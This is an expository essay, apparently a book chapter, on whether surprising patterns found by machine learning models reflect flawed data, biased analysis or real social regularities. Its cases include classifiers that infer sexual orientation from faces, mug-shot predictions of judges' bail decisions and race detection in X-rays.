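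The correction changes the explanation for the skew but not the pictures the program makes, so someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten. Most of the skew now appears to come from training pictures with plain captions, rather than from something the program adds. Seshadri and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting captions to look more like the prompts people use. They treat whether the pictures match the real world as a separate question, because a program could copy its training data exactly and still show women as a far smaller share of engineers than they really are.

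### A network that guessed sexual orientation

In the most disputed case, the pattern is real but the explanation of its cause is doubtful. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study in which they tried to predict from photographs whether people were gay or straight. They used 35,326 pictures of white users from public profiles on an American dating website. About half the pictures came from people seeking partners of the same sex. Wang and Kosinski labelled each person as gay or straight according to this stated preference. In their *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, they argue that people looking for a partner have little reason to lie about it. The labels were therefore probably mostly accurate.

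Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a large existing network that recognises the same person in different photographs and converts each face into 4,096 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to a compressed version of those numbers. This is the same kind of model as the lender's, but a person can't interpret its inputs.

The AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. Human judges who looked at the photographs got 0.61 and 0.54. In a further test, the researchers used only the positions of points on the face. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, reports that the outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

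When Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that the model rated most likely to be gay, the men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, and the women had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. They connected this with the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, gay men were exposed before birth to less than the usual amount of androgens, the hormones behind typically male development, and lesbians to more. The theory predicts somewhat feminine faces in gay men and somewhat masculine ones in lesbians. The researchers thought grooming was unlikely to explain the result, because people can't easily change the outline of their face.

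### Eyeshadow, glasses and camera angle

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell noticed other differences between the same averaged faces. The straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow, and the gay man glasses. To see whether gay and straight people differ in such habits, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions online.

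In the survey, lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more than straight people did, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses, which suggests a difference in taste rather than eyesight. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that hormones might explain the thinner beards in their pictures of gay men. But some men in their 40s who were attracted to men had just as much facial hair as other men their age, which fits fashion better than hormones.

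The survey also allowed a direct comparison with the network. Suppose a rule is given one lesbian and one straight woman and picks the one without eyeshadow as the lesbian, flipping a coin if both or neither wear it. That rule is right 63% of the time. With six more questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, a simple model was right 70% of the time. The network was right 71% of the time for women, from a single photograph. Guessing from height, a physical trait that does differ slightly between the groups, was right only 51% of the time.

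Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed that camera angle could explain the remaining difference, the shape of the face. A selfie taken from slightly below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose and forehead, and one taken from above does roughly the reverse. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high, their averaged faces will differ from those of gay men and women in the way Wang and Kosinski found, even if their skulls are the same. VGG-Face is supposed to ignore such things, but another researcher, Tom White, used its output to distinguish a smile from a neutral expression 92% of the time and to identify the faces turned to the right without error in 576 test images.

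Kosinski and Wang reply that their heatmaps show the model using the face and not the background. That would rule out furniture as a cue, but not makeup, beards or glasses, which are all on the face.

The survey shows that grooming carries enough information to match the network's score for women, but it does not show that the network used grooming. The knee X-ray study left the same gap. The survey team published no similar comparison for men, for whom the network's score was higher. When they suggested that straight men look more tanned because more of them work outdoors, they warned readers against inventing a further story about why.

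### What a 50/50 test leaves out

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, accept the classification results but not the conclusions people drew from them. Their "fallacy" is the idea that science progresses by treating social behaviour like a litmus test, with a yes-or-no answer and no context. People often deliberately signal their orientation through expression, clothes and grooming to those they hope will notice, and a dating profile is a place to do so. If a researcher treats the profile photograph as a neutral record of a face, these signals look like anatomical features.

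Critics also object to testing the classifier on samples that are half gay and half straight, since gay people are a small minority of the population. Suppose 4% of people are gay and a classifier correctly classifies 90% of both gay and straight people. Among 1,000 people, it correctly flags 36 of the 40 who are gay and wrongly flags 96 of the 960 who are straight, so only 27% of the people it flags are gay.

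Kosinski and Wang answer part of this well by pointing out that the result depends on how many people the user flags. In their example, a model with an AUC of 0.91 ranks 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, compared with 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. Someone who wanted to expose a few gay men, and didn't care about missing the rest, could therefore be right most of the time. These figures still assume that the model works as well on the public as on people who posted five pictures to find a partner.

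The argument about base rates shows a limit on what the classifier can do to strangers, but it doesn't help explain why the classifier works. The replications are more useful for that.

### What the replications found

Leuner repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating sites, covering many countries and several racial groups. For single photographs, his version of the network model had an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. A model using only facial landmarks, which capture the shape of the face, had 0.62 and 0.72. He then shrank each photograph to a grid of five by five coloured squares, too coarse to show a nose or a jaw. A model trained on these grids had 0.63 and 0.72, about the same as the landmark model.

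Dawei Wang likewise found, in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), that masked or blurred photographs could still be classified. Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications, which is true as far as accuracy goes. But a model that works without a clear image of the face must be using something other than fine facial anatomy, such as brightness, makeup or the way people take and edit their pictures.

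Not all of Leuner's results favour the critics. When he made beards equally common among gay and straight men, the AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Doing the same for glasses also gave 0.67. So neither cue was essential, although a model that loses one cue can rely on others, as the knee X-ray researchers found. Leuner also found only weak correlations between head angle and orientation, the largest being 0.16. This is some evidence against the selfie explanation, but he had already excluded every photograph with the head tilted up or down by more than ten degrees, which removed the steepest selfies.

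He also tested three pairs of portraits in which Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors had changed their glasses, makeup, facial hair and camera angle to fit opposite stereotypes. The models gave both pictures of each person the same label, though a test of only three people is weak evidence.

His data have a more serious problem, of the kind that spoiled the COVID-19 X-rays. All the straight people's photographs came from one dating site. That site had too few gay users, so Leuner added two others, one for gay men and one for gay women. These two sites supplied more than 90% of the photographs of gay people that he downloaded. A model could do well by recognising which site a picture came from, and Leuner mentions that sites may compress images differently. Wang and Kosinski's photographs came from a single site, so this objection doesn't apply to their main result.

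These findings give little support to the hormone theory. The outline of the face, which Wang and Kosinski had relied on heavily, was among the weakest predictors in Leuner's data, and the eyes were among the strongest. The two samples differ in race and nationality, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

### Which claims survive

The finding that models do better than chance holds up, at least for photographs that people choose and post themselves. Several models have done so on separate collections, and the critics don't deny it. Anyone who dismissed the whole result as junk science went too far.

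The photographs give no real support to the claim about hormones. Kosinski and Wang now write that the study was "neither designed nor intended" to explore the origins of sexual orientation, and that agreement with the theory doesn't prove it. Yet Gelman and colleagues quote the original article as aiming to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation", and the *Author Note* still counts the theory as perhaps the most important reason to think the model detects real facial differences. That argument works only if the other explanations predict different results, and they don't. Less makeup on lesbians, less facial hair on gay men and different camera angles would all produce averaged faces that look gender-atypical. The theory may still be true. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues themselves expect orientation to have some physiological correlates, and Leuner leaves open how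 much of the signal comes from the shape of the face.

Kosinski and Wang mainly reply that the danger to privacy remains whatever causes the differences between the faces. They argue that even if grooming and lifestyle explain all of the differences, people make many of those choices without thinking and can't easily stop. Same-sex relationships are illegal in many countries and punishable by death in some, so even a model that is often wrong could get people killed. This argument is convincing for anyone who has posted pictures like the ones in the study.

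It is less convincing as a claim about every photograph. If the model relies on how people present themselves to possible partners, it may fail on passport pictures, or on people who avoid the usual signals because they are hiding their orientation. There is a hint of this in a study of human judges, who identified gay men with 58% accuracy from pictures on social media, but with only 52% accuracy when friends had posted the pictures. If the model relies on bone structure, changing habits would not protect anyone. The cause therefore affects who is at risk and what they can do about it. Photographs taken in identical conditions, with the same pose and no makeup or glasses, would help to separate the two possibilities. Kosinski later used standardised photographs to study political orientation.

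## The view that the pattern is real

A surprising pattern can also be correct. In 2021 Pierson and colleagues reported a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection in which other networks later "predicted" who drank beer, but the pain result is easier to believe because knee pain has physical causes. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, take it as evidence of knee defects that medicine doesn't yet understand, but add that the study couldn't isolate them. Until someone identifies the cue, it is hard to rule out a shortcut or to use the discovery elsewhere.

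The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan devised a procedure for describing in words a cue that a black-box model uses. They applied it to American judges' decisions, and the result is some of the best evidence so far for the view that a model can detect something true about society that people had missed.

### Predicting judges from mug shots

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected court records and mug shots for arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the photograph alone, trained a second model on the charge, criminal record, age and gender, and then combined the two models.

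On new cases, the combined model had an AUC of 0.780, and a model using only the photograph had 0.625. Guessing gets 0.5, so the photograph accounts for 0.125 of the 0.280 that the combined model gains over guessing, or about 45%. The share is smaller by R², the proportion of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. R² was 0.11 for the combined model and 0.03 for the photograph, which is 27% of the combined model's figure. The face therefore explains between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. By R², though, the combined model leaves 89% of the total variation unexplained.

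The differences between defendants are still large. Judges detained 23.3% of defendants overall, but the detention rates of the quarters with the highest and lowest scores from the network differed by 20.4 percentage points. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points, and the gap between men and women was 10.2. (The comparison flatters the network a little, since its score combines everything useful in the picture, including the defendant's sex, while the type of charge is a single fact.)

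The network might have rediscovered something familiar, such as race. To check, the researchers paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to how people react to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants of the same sex, race and age group a judge had jailed. These guesses should reflect any cue that people can recognise, even if they can't describe it. They guessed correctly 51.4% of the time.

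The known traits and the guesses together explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex accounted for most of that. The known traits explained only 1.6% of the variation in judges' actual decisions and the guesses 0.25%, while the network's score alone explained 3.3%. Controlling for all the traits and guesses lowered the coefficient on the network's score only from 0.70 to 0.62, so the network must have been using something else in the pictures. Ludwig and Mullainathan later repeated their main analyses on 19,009 cases that they had left untouched until the journal accepted the paper, and the results were similar.

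### Putting the cue into words

Ludwig and Mullainathan made pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except in what the network predicted for them. Comparing real mug shots with high and low scores wouldn't have helped much, because any two real faces differ in many ways unrelated to the score.

They used a generative adversarial network, two networks trained against each other. One turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the other is trained to distinguish these pictures from real mug shots. As the second improves, the first has to produce more realistic faces. After training, a small change to the list gives a slightly different but still plausible face, whereas changing the pixels directly would soon have produced something that didn't look like a face. The researchers picked a list at random, calculated which small change would most increase the predicted chance of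 detention, made it, and repeated this hundreds of times. In one resulting pair of pictures, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for one and 41% for the other.

They first tested this "morphing" on age, a cue that everyone knows. They made pairs of faces that differed in predicted age and didn't tell participants what the difference was. With feedback, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

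Then 54 people each looked at 50 pairs that differed in predicted detention. They guessed which defendant the judge would detain, learned the right answer after each guess, and earned money for correct guesses. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. Chicago Booth's *What's the Next Big Question in the Social Sciences?* points out that people may not be able to find patterns in thousands of photographs, but they are good at spotting differences between two things. Participants then described the difference in their own words, and three assistants who didn't know the study's findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of participants had mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

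Many people can agree on a wrong name, so another 343 people rated real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The network tended to predict a lower chance of detention for defendants they rated as better groomed.

To find a second feature, the researchers had to prevent grooming from distracting people again. They matched each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating. They also matched on skin tone, which correlates with the grooming ratings. They then trained a new network on the matched cases, where grooming could not predict the decision, so the network had to rely on other cues. A new group of 52 people looked at morphs based on this network, and about 22% of their comments described a wider, rounder or puffier face. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this feature "heavy-faced", and separate ratings of real mug shots again correlated with the original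 network's predictions.

Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower in the best-groomed quarter than in the worst-groomed, and 7 points lower in the heaviest-faced quarter than in the thinnest-faced. The result for heavy faces barely changes after controls for the known traits, the guesses and grooming. The result for grooming is less secure, because it falls by about half under similar controls and is then only borderline significant. Together, the two features and all the known traits explain just 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the rest is either noise or cues that nobody has named.

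People who work in the courts didn't seem to know about either feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, and nobody mentioned anything about appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few brought up grooming. The staff's guesses about who had been jailed were about as accurate as the network's, but combining the two sets of guesses roughly doubled the R². This suggests that the staff and the network used different information, although the test covered only 360 guesses.

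### The Rorschach test problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that the morphed faces might work like the inkblots in a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever is already on their minds. If an experienced researcher looked at the morphs and came up with a good hypothesis, nobody could tell whether it came from the network or from the researcher. They therefore paid strangers to do the naming.

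Agreement among strangers isn't enough on its own to show that the pattern is real, because people with similar backgrounds have similar preconceptions, and it isn't strange to think that judges jail scruffy people. Other parts of the procedure provide stronger evidence. Participants could hardly have gone from near chance to 67% if the pairs had no consistent difference to learn. A separate group rated the real mug shots, and their ratings still tracked the network's predictions. Participants who had seen mostly different pairs also tended to name grooming, so the answer didn't depend on a few odd pictures.

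A smaller worry is that participants might have noticed one thing and named another that usually goes with it, such as writing "scruffy" when they were reacting to tired eyes. The later ratings would still track the predictions in that case. Two people's grooming ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14, so people didn't agree closely on what "well-groomed" looks like. Averaging about 11 ratings per face in the validation data removes much of this noise. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the procedure also can't find a cue that people have no concept for.

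### Judges, defendants and bail

The network predicts what judges do. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that they are not claiming a mug shot predicts what the defendant will do, which they say would be phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the skull. Released defendants with higher scores from the network were rearrested more often, but the police decide whom to arrest, and they may react to faces the same way judges do. Also, nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the problem of selective labels again.

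Judges may still be using the face as a reasonable guide to risk, so the researchers calculated how good a guide it would have to be. The chance of detention rose by 0.61 points with each one-point rise in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest, and by 0.70 points with each one-point rise in the network's face score. If judges reacted to the face only because it indicates risk, rearrest would have to rise by 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14 points, with each one-point rise in the face score. Among released defendants, it rose by 0.61 points.

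The link could be stronger among the 23.3% whom judges detained. To bring the average for all defendants up to 1.14, the figure for this group, A, would have to satisfy

0.767 × 0.61 + 0.233 × A = 1.14

which gives A ≈ 2.88, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan find this implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making mistakes. Their calculation assumes that judges respond to a given difference in risk by the same amount whatever its source.

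Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether grooming or a heavy face affects judges' decisions. As a first test, they asked people online to choose which of two fictional defendants to detain, and assigned the charge, the criminal record and the morphed face at random. Participants more often detained defendants who had worse records, and those who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Changing the grooming had about the same effect as moving a defendant 4 percentile points in the ranking of predicted risk, and changing the heaviness of the face had about the same effect as moving 6. Because the faces were assigned at random, they couldn't reflect the defendants' real circumstances or how confidently they spoke. But the participants weren't judges and nobody was jailed, and the researchers say that only a field experiment could settle the question.

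In the real cases, money might explain part of the pattern. The researchers counted defendants as released if the judge let them go without bail, or if the judge set cash bail and they paid it within three days. Defendants who were offered bail but couldn't raise the money therefore counted as detained, even if the judge was willing to release them. People who look well-groomed may have more money, or relatives who do. The researchers controlled for socioeconomic status and found that both features still mattered, but they measured it by having strangers rate the mug shots, which is a poor substitute for financial records. So the target may lack some construct validity as a measure of what judges decide. The online experiment is evidence against this explanation, since nobody there had to pay bail.

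If money turns out to be the reason, the network will still have found a real pattern in who waits in jail, but it would be a mistake to describe that pattern as a fact about how judges react to faces.

### Political views in a plain photograph

Photographs that people choose themselves contain many cues besides the face. This was the main difficulty with the 2018 study of sexual orientation, and it also applies to predicting political orientation. Kosinski's 2021 paper *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* reports 73% accuracy in telling liberal from conservative Facebook users. Head direction alone gave 58%, and all the features Kosinski could name gave 59% combined.

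Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) show in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* how easily cues other than the face can influence a network's predictions. They trained networks on photographs of Danish local election candidates, cropping each picture to the face and converting it to greyscale because red and blue stand for left and right in Danish politics. Heat maps showed that the network for men still relied on shirt collars. After they cropped the pictures more tightly, the networks were 61% accurate for both sexes.

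In *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) removed as many of these cues as they could. Their 591 participants, recruited at a private American university, wore a black T-shirt, took off jewellery and makeup, shaved any facial hair and tied back their hair. They sat upright and faced the camera with a neutral expression. A face recognition network turned each picture into 256 numbers, and a linear regression used these to predict the person's score on a five-question political scale. Each prediction came from a model fitted to all the other participants.

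After the researchers removed what age, gender and ethnicity could predict, the correlation between the predicted and actual scores was .22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for about 5% of the variation. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who used the model to guess which of two random participants was more conservative would be right about 57% of the time. Kosinski and colleagues compare the .22 with the correlation between job interviews and job success, which is .20.

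The study's most persuasive result is that the model also worked on the official portraits of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, with a correlation of .13. The model had learned from pictures with no beards, smiles or visible clothes, so it had little chance to learn conservative or liberal habits of dress. A quirk of one photography session would be unlikely to carry over to portraits from three countries.

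The study also reports a correlation of .21 for human raters, but the evidence for this figure is much weaker. It is the highest of 15 results, each based on averaging a different number of ratings per face, and comes from only 145 faces with at least 11 ratings each. A single rating had a correlation of .02. Averaging can cancel out random errors, but averaging 11 such ratings can raise the correlation to about .07 at most. Unless the figure for single ratings is too low, much of the .21 is probably due to chance.

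Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, count the study among recent revivals of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from a person's appearance. People once used physiognomy to justify slavery and forced sterilisation. Part of their objection is that researchers in this field treat a model's accuracy as support for a theory about what links the face to the mind, although accuracy is not evidence about the mechanism. This objection applies more to the 2018 study and its hormone theory than to the study of politics, which lists several possible causes without choosing one.

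The model may also have picked up small differences in how people held their heads. The only clear difference in face shape that Kosinski and colleagues found was that liberals had smaller lower faces, and a slight tilt changes how large a chin looks. The researchers told participants to keep the chin at a right angle to the body. They also averaged the numbers for each face with those for its mirror image, which corrects for turning the head left or right but not for tilting it up or down. They accept that head position might have played some role, though they doubt it was a large one, and suggest using 3D scans.

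Other work suggests that standardised photographs contain much less information than ones people choose. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed strangers' social class from dating profiles with about 57% accuracy, which dropped to 51.5% with standardised pictures. For politics, the correlation was .38 in an earlier sample of a million profile pictures, though that model had far more examples to learn from. A small link between faces and politics probably exists, at least among young and mostly liberal Americans, but its cause is unknown.

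### Checking a model against official statistics

Some of the patterns that models learn can be compared with official figures. An early example used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured how strongly the name of an occupation, w, goes with female rather than male words:

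s(w) = (average cos(w, female words) − average cos(w, male words)) / SD

Here cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction, and SD is the standard deviation of all these cosines. For 50 occupations, they compared s with the percentage of women in each job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found a correlation of .90. The program had picked up the pattern from the way people write on the web, without being given any employment figures.

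Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, did something similar with text from each decade of the twentieth century. The associations in the text changed as women's share of various occupations changed in the census. Where the associations differed from the real shares, they tended to lean toward the stereotypes that people reported in a survey.

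A high correlation shows that a model ranks occupations in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show that the model gets the size of the differences between them right. Suppose women make up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the workers in four jobs, and a model's associations imply 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The correlation is perfect, yet the model exaggerates every difference between the jobs.

Age allows a stricter test because the census records it on a scale everyone understands. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan studied nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and nine language models. The US census shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. Yet the images and the language models both presented women as younger than men across occupations, with the largest gap in jobs with high status and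 pay. When ChatGPT wrote and judged CVs, it treated women as younger and less experienced and gave older men higher ratings.

These models learned a pattern that exists on the web but not in the workforce, so whether it is "real" depends on which population one means. A model that describes online pictures accurately can still do harm if an employer uses it to judge job applicants.

Official figures aren't always a safe standard either. Arrest counts, for example, partly measure where the police patrol. The comparison with the census works because age is easy to define and people have little reason to misreport it by enough to hide a consistent gap. No official figure exists for a question like whether judges respond to a heavy face.

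### Real, but not necessarily fair or fixed

A pattern can be real without being justified. If Ludwig and Mullainathan are right, looking untidy makes a person more likely to be jailed while awaiting trial, although the law requires judges to consider risk. A model that predicted these decisions perfectly would also reproduce the judges' mistakes, so a court that used it to recommend whom to detain would automate those mistakes. A court could also use the model to find and correct them.

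A pattern also doesn't have to be permanent. The associations that Garg and colleagues measured changed as women entered new occupations. Courts could also change how much judges see of a defendant. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that defendants in Chicago appear on a screen whose size the court has changed before, and they suggest varying the size deliberately to test whether appearance matters.

Even a link with a stable feature of the face needn't be innate. Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways faces and politics could become connected, and a correlation of .22 is consistent with any of them. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person starts to behave that way. A person's habits, such as diet or smiling, may gradually alter the face. Or another factor, such as genes, hormones or income, may affect both.

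Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some model outputs can't be explained without an account of social structure, meaning the institutions, rules, norms and resources that shape people's options. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides before an exam to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A for an original and thoughtful paper. The quality of her paper explains why she got the A rather than someone else, but it takes the teacher's rule to explain why there was only one A. If ten students had written papers like hers, nine would still have got a lower grade.

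Much the same holds for the mug shots. Grooming may help explain why a judge jailed one defendant and released another, but it doesn't explain why appearance has any influence at all. Appearance may matter because the hearings often last only a few minutes and defendants usually leave the talking to their lawyers.

Smart and Kasirzadeh also discuss the pay gap between men and women. The philosopher Sally Haslanger sets out three possible explanations for it: women are less capable of well-paid work, more women choose to put children first, or institutions and norms hold women back. As with the lender's two districts, a model that predicts pay from sex would be equally accurate under all three.

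Their argument is convincing but incomplete, because "social structure" can be as vague an explanation as "biased data". Anyone who uses it has to name a particular rule or institution and say what would be different without it. Cash bail is specific enough to test. If it explains why untidy defendants end up in jail, the link between grooming and jail should be much weaker among defendants whom the judge either released without bail or denied bail.

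## Can outside tests settle the matter without opening the model?

Researchers could use court records to check whether cash bail explains the link between grooming and jail, without looking inside Ludwig and Mullainathan's network. The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks people fail to learn about the world from opaque models mainly because they lack evidence about the world, which a model's weights don't contain. If she is right, researchers should be able to settle many disputes by testing a model from the outside. One of the most thorough attempts to do so concerns networks that identify a patient's race from an X-ray.

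### Sullivan's case against blaming the black box

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* begins with a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling ran on a checkerboard. He put two kinds of coins on the squares and moved a coin to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, although the rule allowed coins to stay where they were in the minority. The model shows how individual preferences alone could segregate a city, but not that they ever did. Limited evidence that real preferences have this effect came only years later.

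Someone who runs Schelling's model on a computer doesn't need to know the programming language or follow every coin. The model lacked evidence connecting the coins to real households. Sullivan calls missing evidence of this kind "link uncertainty".

She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is fairly secure, and the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which its builders had expected to be easy. They suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test reveals little about the patient. The model may therefore partly track doctors' decisions to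 order tests. The third is Wang and Kosinski's network for predicting sexual orientation, for which Sullivan calls the link uncertainty "vast". Because people learn different amounts from three equally opaque networks, she concludes that the difference comes from the evidence for the link.

The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is irrelevant. To show that, she would need to compare models that differ in opacity but are supported by equally good evidence. It may also be impossible to check the link without knowing something about the model. What doctors know about moles is relevant only if the network relies on the mole rather than, say, a ruler next to it. Everyone who used Schelling's model knew its rule, but nobody knows the rule a large network has learned.

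Sullivan accepts part of this. She thinks people must know roughly how the model works, but that they can usually learn enough from how engineers trained and tested it and from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that when mistakes would do more harm, people need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency.

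Other philosophers dispute what a model can explain. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech argue that it helps people understand relationships between features in the data, and that nobody should expect it to give the causes. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that researchers usually want to understand the world rather than the dataset, and that a model can suggest causes for them to investigate. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, rejects the analogy with Schelling's coins. She argues that machine learning models are based on real observations from the start, but that people don't know the causal mechanism behind the relationships the models find. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty".

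Jensen's term fits the example of the lender with two districts. The district predicts recorded defaults in all three worlds, and the source question is why it does. The worry about the ruler is the cue question. Outside tests can provide evidence on both.

### Six outside tests

Stratifying means testing the model separately on subsets of cases that are alike in a suspected factor. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 70% of the patients in one group and 30% in another. A network that recognises only the machine will tell the groups apart with an AUC of 0.70. (For any yes-or-no cue present in a share p of one group and q of the other, the AUC is 0.5 + (p − q)/2.) On the portable images alone, the AUC will be 0.5.

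Researchers can also leave out the image and try to predict the outcome from the suspected factor alone. They can blur or crop the input to see what information the model doesn't need. They can train a model on an outcome that the input shouldn't reveal, as researchers did when they predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays. They can test the model on data from another place, time or population, which is called external validation. They can also check the pattern against independent sources, such as bank statements in place of a lender's own records.

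The three explanations for a surprising pattern predict different results:

| Test | If the data are flawed | If the analysis is biased | If the pattern is a social regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratify by a suspected factor | The pattern fades within one scanner or one clinic | It fades if the analyst overlooked that factor, but not if the target is wrong | It remains, unless the factor is part of its cause |
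| Predict from the suspected factor alone | Details of data collection do nearly as well as the model | An overlooked trait, such as age, may do nearly as well | Such factors do much worse, unless they are part of the cause |
| Degrade the input | The model may still work without the parts that should matter | No clear prediction | Accuracy falls when the relevant detail is gone |
| Predict an outcome that should be unpredictable | The model may succeed | No clear prediction | The model fails |
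| Validate externally | Accuracy falls where the fault is absent | Accuracy holds wherever people record the same target | Accuracy holds where society is similar |
| Use independent sources | Better records contradict the old ones | A better measure contradicts the conclusion | The sources agree |

External validation reveals little about biased analysis. The model that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs could have predicted costs accurately in any hospital with the same gap in spending. A flaw in the data also goes undetected if the original hospital and the test hospital share it.

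### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can. The researchers used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one, and included only Asian, Black and White patients. Their three main datasets, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University, each contained more than 220,000 chest X-rays.

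Networks trained to predict patients' race from medical images had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Chest X-ray networks trained on one collection still had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from the others. A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), compared a network with three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, on 480 chest X-rays. It found that the network's internal features contained more information about patients' age, sex and race than the radiologists could see in the images.

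Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation. Black patients have, on average, denser bones and higher rates of some diseases, and the groups might also differ in body size. The team tested what each factor could do by itself, and what the networks could do without it:

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR, 0.57 in CheXpert |
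| Age, sex, diseases and body build combined | 0.65 |
| X-rays of patients with no recorded finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR, 0.94 in CheXpert |

Within groups of similar body-mass index, the networks still had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. The results for disease varied more. A model trained on images with diseases equally distributed had an AUC of 0.75, which is far above chance, but disease could explain more of the networks' performance than body-mass index could.

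Degrading the images didn't locate the cue either. The team used one kind of filter to remove fine texture and another to remove broad shapes, and the networks still performed well after heavy filtering of either kind. Some filtered images no longer looked like X-rays even to the radiologists on the team. When the researchers divided each image into nine squares, one square usually worked almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Even an image of four by four pixels gave better results than guessing.

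Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital also recognised race. A smaller study by Jabbour and colleagues had found an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues think may be due to how that team trained its network. Gichoya's team couldn't identify any specific feature that explained their own results.

### What weak cues can do together

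These tests show that body size or recorded disease can't explain the result alone, but many weak cues could still produce it together. Suppose a cue follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread. Its AUC is then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Combining n independent cues of equal strength multiplies d by √n. A cue with an AUC of 0.61 has a d of about 0.395, while an AUC of 0.97 requires about 2.66. Because (2.66/0.395)² is about 45, a network could reach 0.97 with 45 cues that are each no better than the disease labels. Real cues overlap, so it would need more than 45, but an X-ray has many thousands of pixels. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features might be partly responsible.

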